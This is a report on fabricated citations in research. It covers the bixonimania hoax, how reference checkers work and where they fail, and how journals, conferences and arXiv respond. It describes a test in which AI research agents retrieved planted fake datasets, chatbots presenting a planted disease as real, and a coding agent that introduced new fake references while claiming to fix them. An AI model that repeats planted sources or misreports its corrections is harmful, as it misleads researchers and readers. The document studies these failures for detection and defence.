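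Research tools that search OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar are safer because those databases don't create records for unmatched references. This matters more as tools such as Undermind and Consensus begin to follow citations from one paper to the next. If a database listed invented works, such a tool could reach them without searching for them.

Dropping unmatched references doesn't protect a tool from a false source that someone has uploaded. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI research agents with fabricated datasets instead of papers. The agents retrieved the datasets in 84% of runs, although the user's prompt never mentioned them and they came with only an unsupported description file. The attack succeeded in 62% of runs with Google's Gemini, 55% with Claude and 31% with OpenAI's Codex. These results suggest that an agent often accepts a source because it is available and relevant,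 but the rates don't carry over to fabricated references, because a deliberately planted dataset is more persuasive than a stray line in a reference list.

### The bixonimania experiment

A Swedish experiment traced false information from web pages to chatbots' answers, and a published paper later cited one of the experiment's sources. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a skin condition called bixonimania, which supposedly turned the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. She told Scientific American that she wanted to show her students where language models get their information (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*).

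The team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. The first post appeared in mid-March 2024, and the preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, does not exist, and the name roughly translates as "lying loser".

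The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial with "fifty made-up individuals". It thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery" and mentions funding from the University of Fellowship of the Ring. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and its participants include skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. According to *Nature*, at least one of the papers also stated that it was entirely made up. The second preprint lacks that sentence, but nobody who read its methods or funding statement could have taken it for a real trial.

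The preprint has fabricated references of its own. Three of its nine references have titles about bixonimania and name established dermatology journals, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team told anyone about the disease. A database or crawler that collected the preprint would have collected these too.

Within weeks, chatbots were presenting the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

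Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that a chatbot would first suggest conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. If she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen, it would eventually suggest bixonimania.

She designed the experiment around training, particularly on the web archive Common Crawl. But the April answers appeared too soon for training to be a likely source. A developer would have had to collect the pages, train a model on them and release it within about six weeks of the first blog post. Web search is a far more likely explanation, at least for Copilot and Gemini. The dates also suggest that the answers drew mostly on the blog posts, because the first preprint appeared only four days before the end of April. Answers from later years could have come from either search or training, and the published accounts don't distinguish between them.

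In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published a paper that cites one of the preprints. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. They call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and add that research on the mechanism is under way. For this they cite the second preprint, which is fourth in their reference list and has "an r-BS design" in its title.

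This reference cites a preprint that existed, so, like a reference to one of the fake Zenodo papers, it is not strictly fabricated. A reader could have found the problem only by reading the preprint.

Osmanovic Thunström says that the journal article made chatbots' answers about the disease more confident, because they could now find it in a peer-reviewed source. This is plausible, but she gave no measurements. Comparing chatbots' answers to the same questions before and after November 2024 would have tested it.

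*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* had asked about it, according to the newsletter *aicentral*. *Nature* published its report on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania*, which had been online for 23 months, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several chatbots reportedly began to describe the disease as invented after the *Nature* report. Models that search the web can correct their answers this quickly because they can find reports about the hoax as well as the hoax itself.

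The experiment is strong evidence that chatbots repeat false medical information from the web, but weaker evidence for a loop between models and papers. People planted the disease on purpose, and the accounts don't establish how Banchhor and colleagues found the preprint. If a chatbot suggested it, false information went from the web through a model into the literature, but they may have found it with an ordinary search that involved no model.

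Bixonimania was also easier to pick up than most fabricated references. The word was unique, so a search for it returned only the team's own pages, which were all consistent with each other. A fabricated reference on a popular topic appears among many real papers unless someone searches for its exact title.

### What would count as evidence

To demonstrate a loop, researchers would have to show that a model repeats false references it got from earlier papers. An increase in fabricated references is not enough, because more authors using AI would have the same effect.

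To test for contamination through training, researchers could run the completion test proposed in the previous section on two models from one developer whose training data end at different dates. With search turned off, both models would try to complete fabricated references that first appeared in papers between those dates. The older model could only guess, so its score would show how often a model produces the same false reference without having seen it. A higher score for the newer model would suggest that it had learned the references in training, unless it also did better on plausible references that nobody had published.

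Tay suggests a simpler test, which is to check whether well-known false references from before ChatGPT turn up unusually often in models' answers. If they do, that would show that models can learn a false reference, but not that errors pass from one model to the next, because people created those references.

The benchmark by Xu and colleagues puts a rough upper limit on how often this happens. Their software looked for each suggested title in Google Scholar and then on the open web, so it might have accepted a false reference that earlier papers had cited. The researchers checked 400 of the accepted references by hand, and all were real. If repeated fabrications had made up more than about 0.75% of the accepted references, the sample would probably have included at least one. But the models all dated from 2025 or earlier, so their training data can have included little of the steep rise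 that began in mid-2024. It would be better to test a model trained on papers from 2025 and 2026.

Retrieval is easier to study because researchers can control what a model finds. They could build two private collections of papers, identical except that some papers in one cite known fabrications, and have the same AI research assistant work with each. Any increase in false references would come from the contaminated papers, and the experiment would put nothing false on the public web.

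These tests would show that a model can repeat an earlier fabrication, but the loop also requires an author to publish it. The best evidence would be a saved conversation in which a model suggests a reference that an earlier model invented, and a later paper that cites it. Some journals already ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but a general statement doesn't record which references came from a model.

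## How automated reference checking works and where it fails

A reference checker is software that looks up each reference in databases and flags those it cannot confirm, a check that authors and reviewers often skip. Every step fails for some genuine references, and because these vastly outnumber fabricated ones, most of the references a checker flags can be genuine.

### From a file to a verdict

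The checker first has to find the references. This is easy if the authors supply their LaTeX or BibTeX files, but a PDF mainly records where characters go on the page, not which of them form a title. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, describe building Hallucinator, a free checker, to screen papers as conference chairs. Neither of the two common PDF-reading programs they tried extracted references reliably, so they wrote their own rules for 20 reference formats.

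The software then splits each reference into fields such as authors, title and year. It has to work out where the author list ends and whether a journal name is part of the title. Several tools pass difficult entries to a language model, which can introduce new fabrications. In the documentation for *RefChecker*, another free checker, Russinovich warns that GPT-4o may hallucinate DOIs.

İlter's software next looks up each DOI and compares the title registered for it with the cited title, because a working DOI may belong to another paper. It does the same for arXiv numbers, and also tries the title of the first version, since authors sometimes rename preprints. An identifier that doesn't resolve is only weak evidence that a citation is fabricated. For example, the computing society ACM displays some identifiers that begin with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs, but they are not registered and never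 resolve.

If the identifiers don't show whether a reference is real, the checker searches for the title in several databases, typically Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Tools for computer science also search DBLP, a bibliography of that field. A search can fail for reasons unrelated to the reference. OpenAlex, for example, was down on one of the deadline days for which Stringhini and Blackburn report lookup figures. İlter therefore records "not checked" separately from "not found".

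Some tools also search the web. RefChecker sends suspicious references to a language model, which must find a page dedicated to the work. Another paper that cites the work is not enough, because it may be repeating the same false reference. If the model reports a source, RefChecker compares the cited title, authors and year with that source before clearing the reference.

Finally, a person checks the remaining entries. Hallucinator can't query Google Scholar automatically, so it gives the user a search link for each suspicious one. A fabricated reference can still be hard to recognize. Stringhini and Blackburn found one so plausible that its supposed author, another conference chair, had to check their own publication record.

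### Measuring how similar two titles are

Cited titles often differ slightly from the real ones because of typos or missing subtitles, so most checkers allow for small differences. They use edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, converts it into a similarity score:

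$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Here lev(a, b) is the edit distance, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two titles. Identical titles score 1, or 100%.

One of İlter's chimeric references is a distorted version of the Self-Refine paper, with the words "with GPT-4" added to its title:

- Real title: "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback"
- Distorted title: "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback with GPT-4"

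In lower case and without spaces or punctuation, the real title has 45 characters and the distorted one has 53. Inserting eight characters turns the first into the second, so the similarity is 1 − 8/53, or 84.9%.

Whether a checker accepts this title depends on its threshold. CiteVerifier, which Xu and colleagues built for their audit, requires more than 90% similarity and would flag the title. İlter counts 85% or more as a match and 50% to 85% as a partial match, so the title falls just short of a match. A checker that compared only titles and required 80% would accept it.

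Genuine references can score much lower. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), the letter that reports the *Lancet* audit, gives the example of a paper cited as "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The real title begins "Depression and anxiety symptoms during the transition to early adulthood" and later spells out "ID" as intellectual disabilities. The full title has 100 letters and the cited version has 39, so turning one into the other takes at least 61 edits and the similarity can't exceed 39%. Any threshold low enough to accept this reference would also accept the distorted Self-Refine title.

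Checkers can add other rules. Replacing one technical term in a long title barely changes the score, so İlter also requires every important word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the real one. Abbonato deducts points for wrong authors. When the title similarity is above 80% but the author similarity is below 90%, CheckIfExist calculates

$$\text{confidence} = S_{\text{title}} - 0.5 \times (100 - S_{\text{author}})$$

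where both similarities are percentages. If none of the authors match, the distorted Self-Refine reference drops from 84.9 to about 35. But this works only if the search finds the real paper to compare it with.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 300 of 100,000 references are fabricated, and a checker catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It would flag 285 fabricated references and 997 genuine ones, so only about 22% of its 1,282 flags would be correct.

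The share of flags that are right is the checker's precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

Here p is the share of references that are fabricated, r is the share of those that the checker catches (its recall), and f is the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags. If 3% of the references were fabricated instead of 0.3%, 75% of the references the same checker flagged would be fabricated.

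The audit by Xu and colleagues shows the effect in practice. Of the 2,530 references CiteVerifier flagged, only 739 were invalid. The rest included real academic works and 490 websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources. CiteVerifier wrongly flagged only about 0.08% of the 2.2 million references, far less than the 1% in the example, but 71% of its flags were wrong because confirmed invalid references were even rarer, at 0.03%.

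Precision improves if software checks the flagged references again. Suppose a second check in the example clears 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the fabrications flagged. Precision rises to 73%, and a third check of the same quality raises it to 96%, but the three checks together catch only 86% of the fabrications. These figures assume that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but two databases may well lack the same obscure book.

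Topaz and colleagues reached their precision of 91% with several such filters, one of which used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three reviewers measured the precision without knowing how the software had classified each reference. If 9% of the 4,046 references the audit labelled fabricated are genuine, the system wrongly flagged about four in every million references it checked. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the filters discarded.

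Naddaf and Quill checked by hand the 100 publications that Grounded AI's tool, Veracity, had ranked as most suspicious. They confirmed 65, 22 were false alarms, and 13 were unclear, which implies a precision between 65% and 78%, counted by publication. Precision would probably be lower further down the ranking, where the evidence is weaker.

Naddaf and Quill also report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and flagged 9,000 (1.3%) for a manual check, almost the same share as in the example. The conference's chairs declined to say how many papers they rejected for fabricated references, so we can't calculate the tool's precision from these figures.

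### How the tools compare

RefChecker searches five databases before searching the web. Russinovich and colleagues, who developed the tool, report that one scan of a conference cost about $0.04 per paper, not including the cost of paying people to check the references it flags.

CiteVerifier compares only titles, so it would accept a reference that pairs a real title with invented authors. Shmatko and colleagues list one such NeurIPS reference, which gives the real paper "Expectation maximization pseudo labels" an entirely invented author list. CheckIfExist is a free website that searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares authors as well as titles. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool that works offline and takes seconds on an ordinary laptop. It uses local copies of three databases that mainly suit computer science.

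*CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extract references and compare them with pages from Google and Google Scholar. Anyone can check up to 500 references a day for free on the CiteAudit website, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. GPTZero's tool and Veracity are commercial products that search both scholarly databases and the web.

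The July 2026 review *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. People had judged 33 of the references problematic. The table combines the review's results with those of other tests.

| Tool | Who tested it | Problem references caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | July 2026 review | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 |
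| CheckIfExist | July 2026 review | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 |
| Hallucinator | July 2026 review | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 |
| HalRef | July 2026 review | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 |
| HalluCiteChecker | July 2026 review | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 |
| Hallucinator | Its developers | 107 (total unknown) | 65 of about 2,540 |
| CiteVerifier | Its developers | 739 (total unknown) | 1,791 of 2.2 million |
| CiteAudit | Its developers | 467 of 467 | 100 of 2,889 |
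| GPTZero's tool | CiteAudit's developers | 338 of 467 | 1,358 of 2,889 |
| Veracity | *Nature*'s journalists | 65 of the 100 top-ranked publications | 22 of the same 100 publications |

Hallucinator wrongly flagged 39% of the genuine references in the review but only 2.6% in its developers' test. The developers used 50 NeurIPS papers, which share a format and mostly cite works that the databases cover well. The review used only three documents, so one badly extracted PDF could have caused many of the false alarms. The review also counted wrong venues and DOIs as problems, not just fabrications. Its percentages are therefore rough, but it is the only one of these tests in which outsiders compared several tools. It concludes that the tools are useful for first screening but not for final decisions.

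GPTZero had already listed 100 fabricated references in the 50 papers used in the developers' test. Authors had since corrected 26 of them. Hallucinator flagged 71 of the remaining 74 and found another 36 that GPTZero had not listed. Stringhini and Blackburn take this as a sign that their tool detects more, but GPTZero may have published only some of what it found.

CiteAudit's results look the best, since it caught every fake with a precision of 82%. That precision depends on the share of fake references in the test, which was 14%. If only 0.3% were fake, as in the earlier example, the same error rates would give a precision of 8%. Another table in the paper also contradicts the 82% figure, reporting a precision of 86% for the same system on the same data.

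Yuan and colleagues' result for GPTZero is also doubtful. They report that the company's tool flagged 47% of genuine references, but it flagged only 1.3% of all references at ICLR. GPTZero may have filtered the ICLR flags before passing them on, and the two teams define a fake differently. Yuan and colleagues count a reference as fake if its title, authors, web address or venue is wrong.

Companies that sell reference checkers tend to be more optimistic than these results justify. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley, head of product at Grounded AI, calls the problem "entirely solvable" with the right verification procedures. Of the 100 publications that Grounded AI's tool ranked as most suspicious, 22 were false alarms.

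### Broken text, missing works and unusual authors

Stringhini and Blackburn attributed 32 of Hallucinator's 65 false alarms to faulty extraction, such as a journal name running into the title. Another 23 came from differences in author lists, and the other 10 were existing sources that the tool could not find in its databases or on the web.

The author mismatches mostly reflect different conventions. A paper may cite the editor of a book where the database lists the chapter's authors, or a company where it lists individual people. In eight cases, a database such as Crossref returned no authors.

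A missing author list could cause further problems in CheckIfExist. According to Abbonato's published procedure, the software confirms only authors who appear in all three databases and reports the rest as potentially fabricated. Read literally, the procedure would flag every real author if Crossref returned no authors.

Extraction can also break identifiers, which made the fabrication rate reported in İlter's first audit more than a hundred times too high. Reading the authors' source files avoids most of these errors, but publishers and reviewers often have only a PDF.

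Better extraction doesn't help when the cited work is missing from the databases. The 13 publications that *Nature*'s journalists could not settle included references to non-English regional journals. Stringhini and Blackburn note that no online source lists the papers of certain publishers in fields such as law and the social sciences. Of the 326 references that İlter reviewed by hand, 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar material that the software had not recognised as such.

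These gaps affect some authors more than others. A historian who cites old books in Turkish will probably get far more false alarms than a machine-learning researcher who cites preprints. Tests on well-indexed fields don't show this difference. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its checker classified 88.9% of test references correctly, but all the references came from physics, and 85% of the originals were on arXiv. The researchers work at a company, FirstPrinciples, and tested their own tool.

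### Why chimeric references get through

Nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter found were chimeric, and such references can pass several kinds of check. One credits Zhang, Chen and Zhao with a paper whose title begins "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment". REPE is a real method, but Zhu and five co-authors published it under a title that begins "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners". A search for the false title may not find the real paper, which would leave the software with no author list to compare. The conference in the reference exists, and the DOI has the right prefix for it.

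Another citation attributes "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" to Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen. It resembles a paper with a different title, whose first three authors are Schramowski, Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen. Software that compares only surnames would match all three.

Two of the nine references give the correct arXiv number for the work they distort. One is the Self-Refine reference. The other cites a paper on CodeMixBench, a test for language models, with an altered title and two extra authors. A reader who looks up either number will find a real paper on the expected subject.

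To find chimeras, İlter added a step in which the software searched again for 326 doubtful references and compared the surnames of the best match's first three authors with those cited. It marked 67 references as suspected chimeras, but only two were chimeric. Two others were fabrications that İlter could not trace to any real work, and at least 44 were real publications. The comparison missed seven chimeras because the software found no match for five and classed two as variants of a real title by the same authors.

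A stricter rule would catch more. RefChecker flags a reference with three or more authors if fewer than 60% of those authors match a known paper. The CodeMixBench entry has four authors, two of them real, so RefChecker would flag it for matching only 50% if it found the right paper. But strict rules raise more false alarms. RefChecker's sample output marks "Minh-Thang Luong" as an error because the database has "Thang Luong", although both names belong to the same researcher.

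When a reference's identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, CiteCheck has a second language model review the citation, the record and the first model's reasoning before giving a verdict. This would help with such mismatches, but the Self-Refine title is so close to the real one that it might not trigger the second review.

### Language models as judges

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is easier than running a checker, but it has worked poorly in tests. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit, one at a time, with web search turned on. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than chance. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, at 56%, but it rejected 44 of the 50 valid references along with all 50 invalid ones.

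Such a low score is strange, because random answers would score about 50%. This may partly be because the invalid references were convincing enough to pass peer review. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the valid references were among those that the software had flagged and people later cleared. If so, those references were unusually hard to find. The search function may also not have worked properly, since the researchers used an intermediary service.

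Yuan and colleagues tested slightly newer models, and the results depended heavily on where the references came from. On references that the researchers had altered themselves, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the fakes with no false alarms. On references from real papers, it caught 78% of the fakes but also flagged 1,380 genuine references, so only 21% of its flags were right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better on the real papers, where it caught 75% of the fakes and 46% of its flags were right.

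Yuan and colleagues looked into the poor results by using the models' web versions, where they could follow the reasoning. They found that models don't reliably search even when told to, and that the source of their evidence is often unclear.

Models are more useful for comparing a reference with a record that other software has already found. In CiteCheck, a language model receives both and scores their agreement from 0 to 10. Two thresholds, set on separate data, then sort the reference into one of three classes: correct, a real work with wrong details, or fabricated. Khajavi and colleagues found that this was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than the best general model they tried, even though that model had worked examples in its prompt. The general model still classified about 83% correctly, far better than the models in the test by Xu and colleagues. But all the errors in the physics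 test were artificial ones created by GPT-4o-mini.

Models can also fail to correct their own references. Stringhini and Blackburn had two coding agents write a survey paper and then told them to fix any nonexistent references. Claude Opus 4.5 removed two of its three fabrications. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 started with six, fixed one and introduced another. The researchers tried each agent only once, and newer models may do better.

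### A real source may not support the claim

An existence check compares a reference with a record of the cited work. It doesn't cover the sentence that cites the work, so it can't show whether the source supports the claim. The corrected reference in the dental paper would pass, although the cited preprint doesn't mention ChatGPT. The reference to the bixonimania preprint would also pass, because someone did post that document.

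Developers are not always clear about this limit. Khajavi and colleagues state that CiteCheck does not test whether a source supports a claim. Yuan and colleagues say in their abstract that CiteAudit does, but the procedure they define and test only compares bibliographic details.

Stringhini and Blackburn acknowledge that an AI system could use Hallucinator to make sure all its references exist. They would welcome this, because a reader can at least compare a claim with a real source. But a model that has to replace a flagged reference may choose a real paper on the same topic. The new reference would pass every check described here even if it didn't support the claim. Detecting that requires a person or software to read the cited paper.

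## What publishers, preprint servers and indexers have done

Reference-checking tools wrongly flag too many genuine references to be relied on alone, so the publishers and conferences that use them need people to confirm the flags before deciding what to do with a paper. Most of this checking happens before publication. Publishers have done much less about false references in papers that are already published.

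### Checks on journal submissions

In January 2026, Alison Johnston rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions to the *Review of International Political Economy* because of fake references. Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she finds them with iThenticate, a plagiarism detection program that compares a manuscript's references with published bibliographies. Many genuine references appear word for word in other papers, so Johnston looks up by hand any entry that matches only in part. The journal does not accept resubmissions of manuscripts that contained a hallucinated reference.

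A quarter is far more than any audit has found in published papers, but the figure comes from one month at one journal. With 100 submissions, sampling error alone gives a range of about 17% to 34%.

Some publishers screen on a larger scale. Frontiers built its own AI tool to look for hallucinated references and references to retracted or irrelevant work. It flags around 5% of manuscripts, but Elena Vicario, the publisher's head of research integrity, said some of the flagged references turn out to be fine, so the 5% is not a fabrication rate. IOP Publishing runs Grounded AI's Veracity tool on submissions to all the journals it owns. PLOS told Retraction Watch that it was still exploring options for system-wide screening.

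Publishers also differ in what they do when they find a fabricated reference. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws the submission. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the submission, or let the authors revise it if the findings are unaffected and nothing points to wider misconduct. Wiley said that it may ask authors to clarify "minor issues". Johnston's ban on resubmission is stricter than the general practice of her journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis.

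These four publishers and Elsevier, the five in *Nature*'s sample, said they check references during screening and editing. But each had more than five publications from 2025 with references that the journalists could not validate.

### Conference rules

The machine-learning conference ICLR set out its rules in a blog post, *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*. Authors must disclose their use of language models and are responsible for the output. A hallucinated reference violates the conference's code of ethics and leads to desk rejection (rejection without a completed review). The organisers use AI-text detectors to choose papers for a closer look, but act only if one of the researchers overseeing the reviews finds concrete evidence. The rules also apply to reviewers, who can have their own submissions rejected if they post a very poor review with hallucinated references.

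GPTZero's separate screening of the reference lists, described earlier, flagged 9,000 of more than 700,000 references. The programme chairs told Naddaf and Quill that the flags were in around 1,000 manuscripts. If ICLR submissions average about 39 references, as papers did in Xu and colleagues' conference audit, roughly 6% of manuscripts had at least one flag. Those manuscripts averaged about nine flags each, whereas published papers with fabricated references usually have one or two. Either some submissions had far more fabricated references than published papers usually do, or the software misread whole reference lists. The number of rejections would help show which. ICLR had said in its post that it planned to report on rejections transparently, but the chairs declined to give *Nature* a figure.

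NeurIPS similarly treats hallucinated references as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance, according to Shmatko and colleagues. But when GPTZero found such references in 53 accepted papers, the NeurIPS board responded that the use of language models was "rapidly evolving" and that it was monitoring developments. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, takes this as a sign that the board did not know what to do, and asks whether NeurIPS should retract the papers or let authors correct them. By the time Stringhini and Blackburn tested their checker on these papers, authors had fixed 26 of the 100 references.

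ACL, the language-processing conference, took a harder line and rejected more than 100 accepted papers from its July edition because they cited non-existent literature. The *ACL Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References* (2026) says that the programme chairs found the problem while checking the papers' final versions. Software flagged the references, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The chairs rejected the papers regardless of whether a person or a model had invented the references, although they knew that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL's executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

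Reviewers had already caught many non-existent references, so these 100 papers are the ones they missed. The statement does not name the software. One of the chairs, David Jurgens, wrote HalRef, a checker for papers in ACL's format. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested HalRef and found that it wrongly flagged 53 of 71 genuine references. If ACL used a similar tool, the human check probably cleared many papers that the software had wrongly flagged.

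EMNLP, a related conference, may impose a longer penalty. GPTZero announced that it would check every reference in every submission and that senior committee members would verify the ones it flagged. A paper with any unverifiable reference may be desk-rejected, and all its authors may be barred from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. The conference has reason to be strict, since Sakai and colleagues found fabricated references in more than 100 papers it accepted in 2025. But a real reference can also be unverifiable. *Nature*'s journalists could not verify some references to regional journals in languages other than English, and a two-year exclusion for citing one would be unfair. The policy's fairness therefore depends largely on how the committee uses its discretion.

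### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who post unchecked AI output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output, 404 Media reported. Dietterich's examples were hallucinated references and comments a language model had left in the text, such as an instruction to replace made-up data with real numbers.

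Tay notes that Dietterich announced the ban in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page. arXiv already held authors responsible for everything in their papers and penalised violations of its code of conduct. *Nature*'s *Researchers who use hallucinated references to face arXiv ban* reports that arXiv had no standard penalty for misuse of AI until recently, and that it publicised the ban as a deterrent.

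Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, explained in CERN Courier's *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* (2026) that an algorithm identifies suspect papers and that readers can file complaints about papers already public. A section chair must confirm the decision before the ban begins, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

Dietterich and Sigurðsson give different accounts of what happens after the one-year ban. Dietterich wrote that authors can then post a paper on arXiv only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. For a researcher who relies on preprints, this could be a heavier penalty than the ban itself. According to Sigurðsson, authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension. After three peer-reviewed papers, arXiv typically lifts all restrictions.

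arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. The Decoder reports that some researchers feared abuse through falsely listed co-authors. Sigurðsson said that adding someone without their knowledge is major misconduct and that arXiv would generally refer it to the person's institution. If a paper carries the names of a collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and sanction whoever posted it without clearance, though arXiv may also suspend that person.

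It is unclear how many authors arXiv has banned. The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), drawing on a report in *Nature*, writes that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references, but does not say how many. Sigurðsson did not give a number in July either.

Many papers might qualify. Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv papers from August 2025 contained 3,353 fabricated references. Even if each affected paper had five, more than most have, that would be about 670 papers in one month. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research-integrity scholar Reese Richardson points out that arXiv staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few cases, the risk of punishment may be too low to deter anyone.

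Selective enforcement could still work if a few people cause much of the problem. Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science told *Nature* that he had "informal evidence" that this is true of low-quality AI papers in general. Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, told *Times Higher Education* that she welcomed the ban because it is mainly aimed at them. But Zhao and colleagues found fabricated references spread thinly across many papers, which suggests that banning a few prolific offenders would leave most false references in place.

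Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, objected that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this does not justify letting them post it on arXiv. Both are right. A ban keeps false references off arXiv, but they may still enter the literature elsewhere unless other servers and journals also check for them.

### Limits on preprints

arXiv has also tried to reduce the number of submissions, which affects fabricated references only indirectly. In October 2025 it tightened its rules for computer science and stopped accepting review papers there unless they had already passed peer review. Reviews had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles in the *Lancet* audit, so this could keep out some of the worst-affected papers. But *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that there are almost six times as many AI-generated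 papers of other types on arXiv. The rule could also cut submissions on computers and society by half.

In January 2026, arXiv began to require an institutional email address, plus either earlier publications or a recommendation from an established user. Since 1 October, it has limited each author to two submissions a month. According to The Paper, arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day, and almost 4,000 papers were waiting in late October. Victor Galitski, a physicist at the University of Maryland, warned that co-authors can get around the cap by taking turns to submit. arXiv received about 40,000 papers in September and 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

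SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, limits each author to one paper per week. Its director, Philip Cohen, said that several papers in quick succession are often a sign of AI-generated work. Enforcing this limit does not involve looking up references. arXiv is testing moderation tools based on language models, but Dietterich said that they are far from ready for use.

### How well screening works

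Joe Shockman, chief executive of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that Veracity flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions as in publications. The figure for submissions comes from pilot programmes with publishers. Naddaf and Quill infer that publishers catch a large proportion of these references. Taken at face value, the ratio means that about nine in ten disappear before publication.

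Grounded AI has a commercial interest in this figure, because a high count in submissions is a good reason to buy its product. The ratio also compares flags rather than confirmed fabrications, and the article does not give the underlying counts.

Zhao and colleagues' results look much worse. They estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references pass arXiv's moderation, and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain when a journal publishes the paper. But the second figure leaves out rejected manuscripts, which Shockman's includes, so journals could still be keeping out many false references by rejecting the worst submissions.

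A rough calculation shows how far this could reconcile the two. On arXiv, fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in rejected submissions as in accepted ones. Suppose the same holds for journals, that a journal accepts 30% of its submissions, and that 85.3% of the fabrications in accepted papers survive. If the rate in accepted manuscripts is 1, the rate in all submissions divided by the rate in published papers is

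$$\frac{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 4.5}{0.853} \approx 4.0$$

Even a journal that rejected almost everything would reach only 5.3, so rejections on this scale could explain about half of the tenfold difference. Journals may be better than arXiv at rejecting manuscripts with false references, and some of the flags must be false alarms. Timing could also contribute, because the problem was growing and the pilots may have covered newer manuscripts than the publications. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of affected papers rose by about two-thirds between 2025 and early 2026.

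Authors can send a rejected manuscript to another journal, so the tenfold figure is compatible with individual journals keeping out fabricated citations fairly well while many of the ones they reject are published elsewhere.

The rejections at ACL are better evidence that checking references works. The final check kept out more than 100 papers that had passed peer review and were about to appear. The statement does not show how many the check missed. Sakai and colleagues could find out by repeating their audit on the 2026 proceedings, since their figures for 2024 and 2025 provide a baseline.

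### Correction, expression of concern or retraction

A journal that learns of a fabricated reference in a published paper can correct the reference, retract the paper, or publish an expression of concern, which warns readers while the journal investigates.

Publishers have usually neither corrected nor retracted papers with fabricated citations. Topaz told Lin that 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had no correction or retraction when his team checked, which leaves about 45 that did. The team checked in February 2026, three months before the audit appeared, and most of the affected papers were recent, so many publishers may not have known about the problem. Checking the same papers again now would show more clearly whether publishers act once they have been told.

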